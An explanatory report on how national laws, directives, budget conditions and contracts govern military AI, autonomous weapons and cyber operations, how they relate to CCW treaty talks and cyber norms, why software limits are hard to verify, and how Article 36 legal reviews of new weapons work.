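# National Rules for Military AI, Autonomous Weapons and Cyber Operations, and Their Relation to Arms Control

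## What is domestic governance of military technology, and how does it differ from arms control?

Domestic governance of military technology consists of the rules a state sets for its own development, purchase, use and export of weapons and other military systems, and the offices that apply those rules. Examples include a law against making landmines, a defence ministry's directive on testing, a parliament's refusal to fund a programme, and a clause in a software contract. In arms control, states agree with one another to restrict weapons or their use. The agreement may be a treaty, which is binding under international law, or a political commitment, which is a public promise between governments that has no legal force.

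The main difference is whose consent each one needs. A government can adopt a national rule alone, in as much detail as it likes, and drop it just as freely, while arms control needs the agreement of at least one other party. That makes arms control slower, but it gives each party a claim on how the other behaves, which a national rule cannot. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study by the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that such agreements are the exception among military rivals, partly because the openness that would reassure a competitor can also expose weaknesses in one's own forces. The study uses the term "arms control" more broadly than most, and includes unwritten restraint such as the Soviet and American decisions not to pursue neutron bombs.

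Most of what states have agreed on military AI so far is political. The Netherlands and South Korea lead a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), a comment from a Japanese foreign-policy institute, describes as voluntary coordination rather than treaty negotiation. Talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Many commentators want both international and domestic rules. Brookings' *It's time to start thinking about governance of autonomous weapons*, an early commentary, judged a total ban hard to enforce and called for both. The Center for Security Policy Studies' *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* (2026) proposes that the United States lead treaty talks while regulating its own forces.

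### Where the two meet

A treaty binds states, but prosecuting individuals who break its rules requires national law. The OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, explains that Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore obliges every party to adopt the "necessary measures" at home. The basic measures include a prohibition, penalties, controls on dangerous chemicals and a national authority to run the system. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 parties had reported implementing laws by July 2025, and 130 of those had laws covering all the basic measures. About a third of the parties therefore had gaps or no reported law, 28 years after the convention took effect. These figures rely on governments' own reports, and only nine of the 27 parties with no reported law answered the OPCW's latest request for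 information.

A national rule sometimes comes before the treaty. According to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation*, Belgium banned anti-personnel mines by statute in 1995, two years before states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, and cluster munitions in 2006, two years before the treaty on them. Belgium's ambassador to the United Nations, Reyn (1996), told the UN in *Letter dated 17 October 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Belgium* that two acts had outlawed the use, production, acquisition and stocking of mines and gave the authorities three years to destroy their stocks, apart from a limited number for research and training.

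The mine treaty later influenced Belgian law in turn, as Belgium amended its mine law to comply fully with the treaty, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*. Belgium's 2006 weapons law now provides the criminal penalties that the cluster munitions treaty requires and forbids financing companies that deal in the weapons, according to a country profile from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2018). None of this proves that the Belgian laws caused the treaties. Belgium also helped draft both treaties, and a country that campaigns for a ban abroad has good reason to pass one at home.

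### National instruments, from hardest to easiest to change

National rules differ a great deal in how firmly they hold.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can revoke it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | A constituent assembly, or parliament and voters by a special procedure | The same bodies, by amendment; courts and governments can also reinterpret it | Courts may strike down the act, if they accept the case |
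| Statute | The legislature | The legislature, by a new law | Criminal penalties or court orders if the law provides them; otherwise pressure from legislators |
| Budget condition | The legislature, in a law that grants or authorises money | The legislature; many conditions also lapse with the money | Officials have no authority to spend; those who spend anyway risk discipline or prosecution |
| Executive directive | A president, minister or defence secretary | The same office, under the same person or a successor | Internal discipline; outsiders can seldom sue |
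| Doctrine and rules of engagement | Military staffs and commanders, sometimes with ministers' approval | The issuing authority or a superior | Punishment for disobeying an order; for straying from doctrine, often only criticism |
| Contract term | The defence ministry and a supplier | Both parties, by amendment; the ministry can often end the contract | The supplier may suspend service or claim damages |

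Constitutions seldom mention particular weapons. Japan's comes closer than most because Article 9 renounces war. Amending the article requires a two-thirds vote in both houses and a referendum, but in 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted it, without an amendment, to let Japanese forces defend an ally in some circumstances. More often, a constitution matters because it determines who writes the rules under it. In the United States, Congress funds and regulates the armed forces, and the president commands them.

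Congress does much of this regulation through one annual law, the National Defense Authorization Act. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills that must pass every year, and counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, many of them meant to speed adoption rather than restrain it. The 2026 act also covers cyber operations. For example, it orders the head of US Cyber Command to establish planning processes (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

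A statute can also make an existing policy harder to reverse. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write this standard into law and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft is not binding, but if Congress enacted it, a later defence secretary could not revoke the standard. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include safeguards of this kind in the final act.

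Budget conditions are formally statutes too, but many of them expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) provides money for a single fiscal year. Section 221 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) extends a limit on funds for research with certain academic institutions. Budget conditions can stop a programme without anyone first winning a lawsuit, but a condition with an end date needs a new majority to renew it each time it expires.

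American landmine policy shows how easily an administration can reverse an executive directive. The policy has changed direction three times under four administrations, each time without a vote in Congress. In June 2022 President Biden replaced the first Trump administration's looser policy with Obama's, which barred anti-personnel mines except in defence of South Korea (Kimball and Gordaneer, *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*, 2022). In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the Biden-era rules and ordered a replacement policy within 90 days.

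Doctrine is a military's standard teaching on how to fight, and it leaves room for judgement. Rules of engagement are orders on when and against whom the military may use force. Commanders can tighten or loosen them during an operation and often keep them secret. At this level, a government can abandon a practice without repealing a law. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that a multinational group on protecting civilians in combat met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 with no American delegation, though the United States had co-founded the group.

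Contract terms are the newest of these instruments to attract attention. The wording published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* bars the company's system from directing autonomous weapons on its own "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Department drops such a requirement from its policy, and no law imposes one, the prohibition narrows. The contract also ties testing to Directive 3000.09 as dated 25 January 2023. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether citing a dated edition holds the parties to the old text after the Department rewrites it. If it does, a contract term could outlast the directive it cites. The ranking is also only a rough guide because amending a contract takes two signatures and amending a directive takes one, and because a statute without penalties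 may restrain soldiers less than an order their commander enforces.

### Three technologies that depend on software

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, a long-standing example, circles over an area for hours and attacks a radar station when it detects the right emissions. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words, but countries disagree on the details. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that India, Japan and Singapore want the UN talks to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because they fear a broader definition would include ordinary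 guided missiles. Britain and New Zealand, among others, answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The terms are also disputed in Washington, where Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap.

A decision-support system proposes targets or plans to people but does not release a weapon. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines satellite and drone images with other data and marks possible targets, and people decide what to strike.

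An offensive cyber operation is an action through computer networks meant to disrupt, damage or manipulate another party's systems. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious code that researchers discovered in 2010. It drove centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

Much of the capability of military AI, autonomous weapons and cyber operations lies in software, which is easy to copy, easy to change and hard to see from outside. Stuxnet spread to computers far from Natanz, and outsiders studied it. A "smart" bomb may look exactly like a "dumb" one, as CNAS points out, and a state could let inspectors examine its software and then update it after they left. A defence ministry can check software more easily than a foreign inspector can, because it can demand code and test records from its own staff and suppliers. But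 updates are a problem for the ministry too, since a single one can turn a weapon it has approved into one that nobody has tested.

### The law of armed conflict

National rules and arms control both rest on the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists its core duties, which apply to every attack, with or without AI. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and aim only at military targets. They must not attack when they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions, including checking the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. These duties fall on people and states. CCW members have agreed, as Bruun and colleagues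 recount, that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", but not on whether the law already requires human control over autonomous weapons. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross think it does, while the United States regards human control and judgement as useful ways to comply rather than as existing legal duties. The law also sets no numerical threshold for "excessive" harm, so national directives and rules of engagement supply much of the practical detail.

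### Five tests for doing more than a treaty

Whether a national rule can do more than a treaty depends on the measure. The two can be compared by how many of the important states they bind, how clearly they separate what is allowed from what is banned, how well they are obeyed, how long they last, and whether they lead other states to follow. A rule can do well on one of these measures and badly on the rest.

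A national rule covers only one state, while the Chemical Weapons Convention covers 193. But a treaty's effect also depends on which states join. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom CNAS quotes, doubts that anyone could call a ban successful if most of the world ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon did not. A rule that the largest producer adopts alone may affect more weapons than a treaty among countries that never wanted them.

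Rules must be precise enough for soldiers and rivals to tell when someone has broken them. CNAS found that flat prohibitions such as "no gas" generally held up better than rules that allowed submarines or bombers only in some circumstances. Complicated terms worked mainly where few parties had to agree, as in the Soviet-American missile treaties, and a state writing rules for itself has only one party to satisfy. The Senate committee's draft would require a means of shutting a system down, a fail-safe for manual control and records of how the system selected its targets. But drafting alone does not guarantee clarity, and the Arms Control Association notes that the phrase the draft elaborates, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition.

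CNAS concluded that an arms control agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding treaties when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second, yet they have kept to the Australia Group, an informal 1985 arrangement that limits exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. When states held back, it was usually because they feared the enemy would reply in kind. This is also a problem for national rules, because a state that binds only itself has no promise from its rival in return. CNAS allows that a state's own sense of what is acceptable can also restrain it, and training and discipline at home can strengthen that sense.

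How long a rule lasts depends partly on how hard it is for a government to abandon it. American landmine policy reversed when the presidency changed hands. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the treaty has no provision for suspension, and that the other parties rejected Ukraine's attempt to suspend its obligations. The treaty allows withdrawal only for countries that are not at war, and some such countries have withdrawn.

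The remaining test is whether other states adopt the same rules. States join a treaty by signing and then ratifying it. Ratification is a state's formal declaration to the other parties that it accepts the treaty as binding, usually after approval at home, often by a vote in parliament. A national rule has to spread by example, by pressure, or through the terms on which a state sells its weapons. It is hard to prove that a rule has spread in these ways, because two governments can independently adopt the same rule for the same reasons.

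## How far have international negotiations got, and why are these technologies hard to control by treaty?

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013 but have not yet begun to negotiate a treaty. In November 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed to write a text on these weapons by 2028, but they left open whether it will be legally binding. On military AI in general and on cyber operations, governments have agreed mainly on voluntary principles. Treaties are hard to agree on partly because the United States and Russia oppose new binding rules on autonomous weapons, and partly because checking a limit on software would take more openness than most armed forces would accept.

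### From expert meetings to a draft text

The CCW dates from 1980 and regulates weapons through five protocols, each of which covers one category and binds only the states that accept it. The parties adopted the newest protocol in 2003. After a decision in 2013, they held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, which has worked under a series of mandates.

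| Year of decision | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area |
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

An "instrument" can be any agreed text, binding or not. The 2023 mandate added that the group should work "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch disarmament mission, which chaired the group from 2024, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The latest mandate uses the verb "elaborate", as did the 2021 decision recorded by the United Nations (2022), but the group's expected product has changed from possible measures to parts of a text, and then to the text itself.

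The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises them in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The elements cover weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, the narrower wording that India, Japan and Singapore had favoured. They leave out cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Under the elements, states should keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

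Most of this spells out existing duties. Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements did not in themselves "create new legal obligations", according to a United Nations transcript. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised the draft for reflecting where states had converged, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). But the ICRC has also pointed out that the group never agreed on what to prohibit. 日本時事新聞 reports that a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had broad support but did not reach the final text.

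Even so, more than 70 states had accepted the elements as a basis for negotiation by September 2026, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. A year earlier, 42 states had backed a joint statement to that effect.

### What the Seventh Review Conference decided

At their meeting in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, the parties gave the expert group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will meet for ten days a year and report to the parties' annual meeting in 2028, but there is no deadline for a treaty. The report must recommend a legal form for the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

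Supporters of a treaty had asked for much more. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days a year for two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and ten days of meetings a year. It argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The final decision adopts Schialer's 2028 end date and the American proposal of ten days a year, but does not settle whether the text will be legally binding.

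The number of states that wanted a binding instrument depends on how the question is worded. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts them all as supporters, but the legal news service Jurist describes the same 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Either way, they make up a large majority of the CCW's 128 parties if most of the 98 belong to it, though the count comes from a group that campaigns for a treaty.

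The parties did not vote, so no tally lists the opponents, but accounts from Geneva agree that Russia and the United States were among them. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written in open support of a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few people in the room seemed to understand, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained an instruction for the experts to "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

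Under the consensus rule, a single objection can stop a decision, so the majority could also have blocked the weak text. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate for less than a protocol. The majority accepted the text anyway, presumably because the alternative was no mandate. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward", according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have to write a whole text, but any party can still block a binding one in 2028, just as Russia blocked the word "negotiate".

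The rule affects procedure as well as substance. The conference never adopted its agenda or its rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞. On the eve of the meeting, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia was expected to object to letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak. A similar dispute caused the parties' 2024 meeting to be held informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). The 2025 meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

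### Votes in New York and summits on military AI

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can block a resolution there. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both, then joined Russia in voting against the 2025 text. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China abstained. The use of "instrument" rather than "treaty" may help to explain why the resolution drew many more states than the 98 in the campaign's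 count.

UN General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not bind states, but a majority there can open treaty talks. It did so for nuclear weapons in 2016, and 122 states adopted a ban the following year without any nuclear-armed state taking part. Løvold concludes that states serious about regulating AI weapons must now look outside the CCW. 日本時事新聞 points out that without the United States, China, Russia and North Korea, a protocol would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The choice of forum is therefore partly a choice between a stronger text and the participation of more military powers. The CCW does not guarantee that participation, however, since a state can agree to a protocol there and then decline to join it.

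The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have lost the support of major powers over time, even though their documents are only political commitments. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. The hosts did not invite Russia, and Israel attended but did not endorse the text. The United States also launched its own non-binding Political Declaration there, which Breaking Defense (2023) describes as based on Pentagon policies. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

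### Voluntary norms for cyber operations

Cyber diplomacy has produced wider agreement than the talks on autonomous weapons, but the agreed rules are also voluntary. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. A few of the norms are restraints, under which states should not attack another country's computer emergency response teams, intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Most of the others concern cooperation, such as answering requests for help, reporting software vulnerabilities, protecting supply chains and respecting human rights online.

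The norm on infrastructure applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a state that considers its operation lawful can also consider it compatible with the norm. Agreement did not quickly lead to restraint either. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

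A working group open to all UN members took over the subject and adopted its final report in July 2025, as Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* recounts. The report created a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism, which also works by consensus. States can use it to discuss the norms, build up weaker countries' defences and argue about whether they need new binding law. It has no inspectors and no power to rule on who carried out an attack.

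### Why inspection can defeat an agreement

Political opposition explains much of this record, but even governments that wanted limits would have to decide how to verify compliance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman start by asking why two rivals seldom agree to arm less, when both could often gain from the money saved.

Their explanation is a conflict between transparency and security. Each side will keep a limit only if it can see that the other is keeping it too, so each has to open its bases, factories or records. But a rival can use the same access to learn where the weapons are, how many work and how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if the least inspection that would reassure one side is no more than the most the other can safely allow. Otherwise, the deal fails even when both governments want it.

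Coe and Vaynman test the idea on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. These rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. A state's fear of inspection can be reasonable. In Iraq, American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on the security services that also protected Saddam Hussein from a coup.

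In other Cold War cases, the two requirements were compatible. Satellites could count missile silos, so the Soviet-American agreements of 1972 needed no inspectors on the ground. Each side could detect a large violation from a silo count without learning much about how to destroy the missiles.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked which technologies permit such bargains. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, and they argue that this alone does not prevent control. In their view, whether a technology can be controlled depends on two properties. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors must monitor more closely when the two are hard to tell apart. The other is how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors who examine a widely used technology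 will learn about many things besides the weapon in question.

Civilian and military uranium enrichment are hard to tell apart, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But a country has few enrichment plants, and inspectors can watch them closely without entering military sites such as air bases. When a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it is also widely integrated, inspectors need deep access, and the state has a great deal to lose by granting it. Much military software has both traits, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for cooperation.

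### A drone with a software switch

Suppose a treaty allows semi-autonomous drones and bans autonomous ones. A state owns 10,000 small attack drones, each with a camera, a processor, a radio and an explosive charge. With the current software, an operator picks a target on a screen and the drone steers itself into it. A software update would let the drone search an area and pick its own target. An army facing heavy jamming has a strong reason to install the update, because jamming can cut the radio link before the operator has chosen a target.

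An inspector who opens the drone before and after the update finds the same parts. Satellites cannot help, because the treaty does not limit the number of drones. The inspector has to examine the software. Both versions may recognise a tank equally well, and the difference may be in a short piece of code that determines whether the drone waits for an operator's confirmation.

Reading the code carries the risk that Coe and Vaynman describe, because it could reveal which vehicles the drone recognises, which decoys fool it and how it behaves when it loses its signal. An enemy with that knowledge could make the whole fleet much less useful, so the owner has good reason to refuse inspection even if it is complying with the treaty.

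Even if a state consents to an inspection, the inspector checks only one version of the software on one day, and, as CNAS warned, the state can install another after the visit. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, could confirm that a drone still carries the approved version without revealing the file's contents. But someone must first establish what the approved version does, and the method cannot account for drones that the state never declares. Continuous checks on the update system would make it harder to change the software undetected, but they would also reveal more about the state's forces.

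Vaynman and Volpe's two properties make the case even harder. Farmers and film crews use drones with similar cameras, chips and navigation software, and an army may send updates to drones, vehicles and headquarters through the same network. Inspectors who monitored that network would see far more than one weapon. The drone also raises a problem that their basic contrast between military and civilian use does not cover, because the permitted and banned versions are both military. Even if inspectors knew that a factory made only weapons, they could not tell from that which version its drones were running.

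Cyber weapons may be the extreme case of weapons that lose value when inspected. Many depend on a flaw in the target's software that its owner has not discovered. A state that showed such a tool to inspectors would give the other side what it needed to repair the flaw, and the tool would stop working.

### Can a treaty work without inspectors?

Supporters of a treaty reply that many rules of war have never included intrusive inspections. They often cite the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned the weapons before any army had used them widely. It had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, and they include the United States, Russia and China. The protocol does not provide for inspections, and no army has made blinding lasers a regular weapon since.

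The protocol on blinding lasers shows that major powers can accept a binding limit without inspectors, but it is weaker evidence that the limit restrained them. It bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but still allows militaries to use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and disrupt sensors. Armies gave up little because they had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier. Autonomy offers them much more, including the ability to continue attacks under jamming and to run large numbers of drones with few operators, so the temptation to cheat would be greater.

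Violations would also leave different evidence. Doctors could examine survivors of a blinding campaign for characteristic eye injuries, but the crater from a drone strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. The drone's records might settle the question, but the state that launched it usually holds them, and the explosion may destroy the copy on board.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent. It also has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. The programme was easy to hide among laboratories that also did civilian work, and in this respect biological weapons resemble software more than lasers do. Most parties still appear to have kept the convention, so a treaty without inspectors can hold for states that have little wish to cheat, but it can fail to stop a state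 that wants to.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid some of these difficulties by regulating conduct that leaves evidence outside the machine. Witnesses, wreckage and satellite images may show that a weapon patrolled for days, flew into a town or attacked a prohibited type of target. The experts' elements already call for limits on duration, area and type of target, so the text due in 2028 could include rules that outsiders can partly check without seeing the code. Outsiders would still struggle to tell whether a person had approved a particular strike.

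## How do legal reviews of new weapons work, and can they cope with AI?

In a legal weapons review, a state checks whether its forces can lawfully use a new weapon before it fields it. Reviewers can cope with AI reasonably well when a weapon has a narrow task and engineers have tested it in the conditions where soldiers will use it. Software that keeps changing is harder to review, and so are tools that only suggest targets to people. Few states appear to carry out reviews, and those that do rarely publish the results.

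### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Each party must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds it, would prohibit the use of a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", in some or all circumstances. During the drafting, some governments wanted an international body to judge new weapons, as Goussac and Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The idea won little support, so each state reviews its own weapons.

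The duty to review covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so a government that pays a university to explore an idea for one must already consider the law. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that a light check is enough at that stage and that reviewers should look harder as the weapon takes shape. A state that buys a finished weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another government's approval. According to a Belgian officer quoted by the ICRC, Belgium reviews every weapon that is not yet in its arsenal, and any weapon it already owns if a modification changes its function.

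Article 36 does not prescribe how states must review weapons or who must do it. In its commentary, the ICRC infers a duty to set up internal procedures and adds that other parties can ask about them, but no state has to publish its findings. A standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser can carry out the review. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review a complex AI system, since the engineers who understand it would be out of reach. The review is purely legal, so reviewers do not have to consider whether the weapon is ethical or worth its price.

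### Who carries out reviews

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. But The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 Australian commentary cited by Buchan, estimates that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The true number may be higher, because a state can review its weapons without telling anyone. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) uses questionnaires sent to officials to describe the procedures of nine countries, which are New Zealand, the United States and seven countries in Europe.

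The United States has not ratified the Protocol. It set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, and conducts them under Defense Department policy. It has told the UN that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", the unwritten law that arises from what states generally do and accept as binding. Israel is also outside the Protocol and calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure it uses only lawful weapons. Buchan knows of no other state outside the Protocol that conducts reviews.

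The ICRC argues that non-parties must still review new weapons, because the Geneva Conventions oblige every state to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. Buchan partly agrees, but thinks this duty only requires states to check a weapon before it reaches the battlefield, not to carry out the earlier and wider scrutiny that Article 36 demands.

American legal reviews cover weapons and weapon systems but not other "means" of warfare, so in that respect they are narrower than Article 36 requires. According to a US statement in CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a guide from a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, American lawyers first review the weapons themselves and then review specific operations. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials in a separate policy review.

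### Reviewing a loitering munition

Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it attacks. The drone carries a camera and a small armour-piercing charge, and its software recognises armoured vehicles and steers the drone into them without an operator's approval. The weapon and its figures are hypothetical, but the steps broadly follow Buchan's order.

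The reviewer first needs a description of the weapon and its intended use. The review covers normal use, not every possible misuse. The description has to include the camera and the recognition software, because the munition cannot attack without them. It should also state which vehicles the software is designed to recognize, where the army plans to send the munition, how long it flies and whether an operator can call off the attack.

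The lawyer then checks the munition against specific bans in the treaties the state has joined, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. An ordinary explosive charge passes, and no treaty yet bans a weapon for selecting its own targets.

The general rules are harder to apply. International law forbids weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, which raises little difficulty for a charge built to pierce armour. It also forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target, and whether this munition complies depends on its software. Commanders usually judge distinction, proportionality and precautions at the time of an attack, because they know the situation on the ground. With this munition, the commander chooses an area and a time, and the software finds the vehicle later. The reviewer therefore has to consider whether a commander could know enough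 at launch to obey the law.

Lawyers disagree about whether reviewers must also apply the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". If reviewers must apply it, a weapon could fail its review because people find it abhorrent for a machine to select human targets. Buchan thinks that state practice does not support this reading and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules.

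### What the tests would have to show

Suppose the manufacturer reports that the software recognises 95 percent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for armour. The lawyer cannot judge those rates without knowing how many civilian vehicles the munition will fly over.

| | Open front | Road near a town |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles in the area | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles in the area | 20 | 1,000 |
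| Armoured vehicles recognised, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles mistaken for armour, on average | 0.2 | 10 |
| Share of "armoured vehicles" that are civilian | 2% | 51% |

Near the town, about half of the vehicles the software picks out would be civilian. Although the law sets no acceptable error rate, a lawyer could hardly approve the munition for that road but might well approve it for the open front.

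The size of the trial also matters. If the software misidentified none of 300 civilian vehicles in testing, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A perfect score in a trial of that size would therefore not rule out the result on the town road.

The rates also hold only for the conditions of the trial. Buchan imagines an armed ground vehicle that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. For the munition, the lawyer would want separate results for forest, snow, desert and town, for day and night, and for vehicles partly hidden by trees or nets, because an overall average could conceal a very poor result in one of these settings.

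Testers should separately check how the weapon responds to decoys. An inflatable tank in an empty field only wastes a munition, but one beside an apartment block could draw a strike that harms civilians. Tests should also include vehicles that resemble armour, such as excavators and armoured ambulances. The law protects an armoured ambulance even if it has the same hull as a troop carrier. Enemies can also create false targets on purpose. Buchan mentions that they could alter a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport.

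With these results, the reviewer can set conditions. The reviewer might allow the army to use the munition only in a mapped area away from towns, in daylight, after scouts have counted the civilian traffic, and only with the software version the testers examined. These limits must then go into the rules of engagement or the operating manual, or commanders will not know about them. Australia's guide expressly allows reviewers to find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to such considerations.

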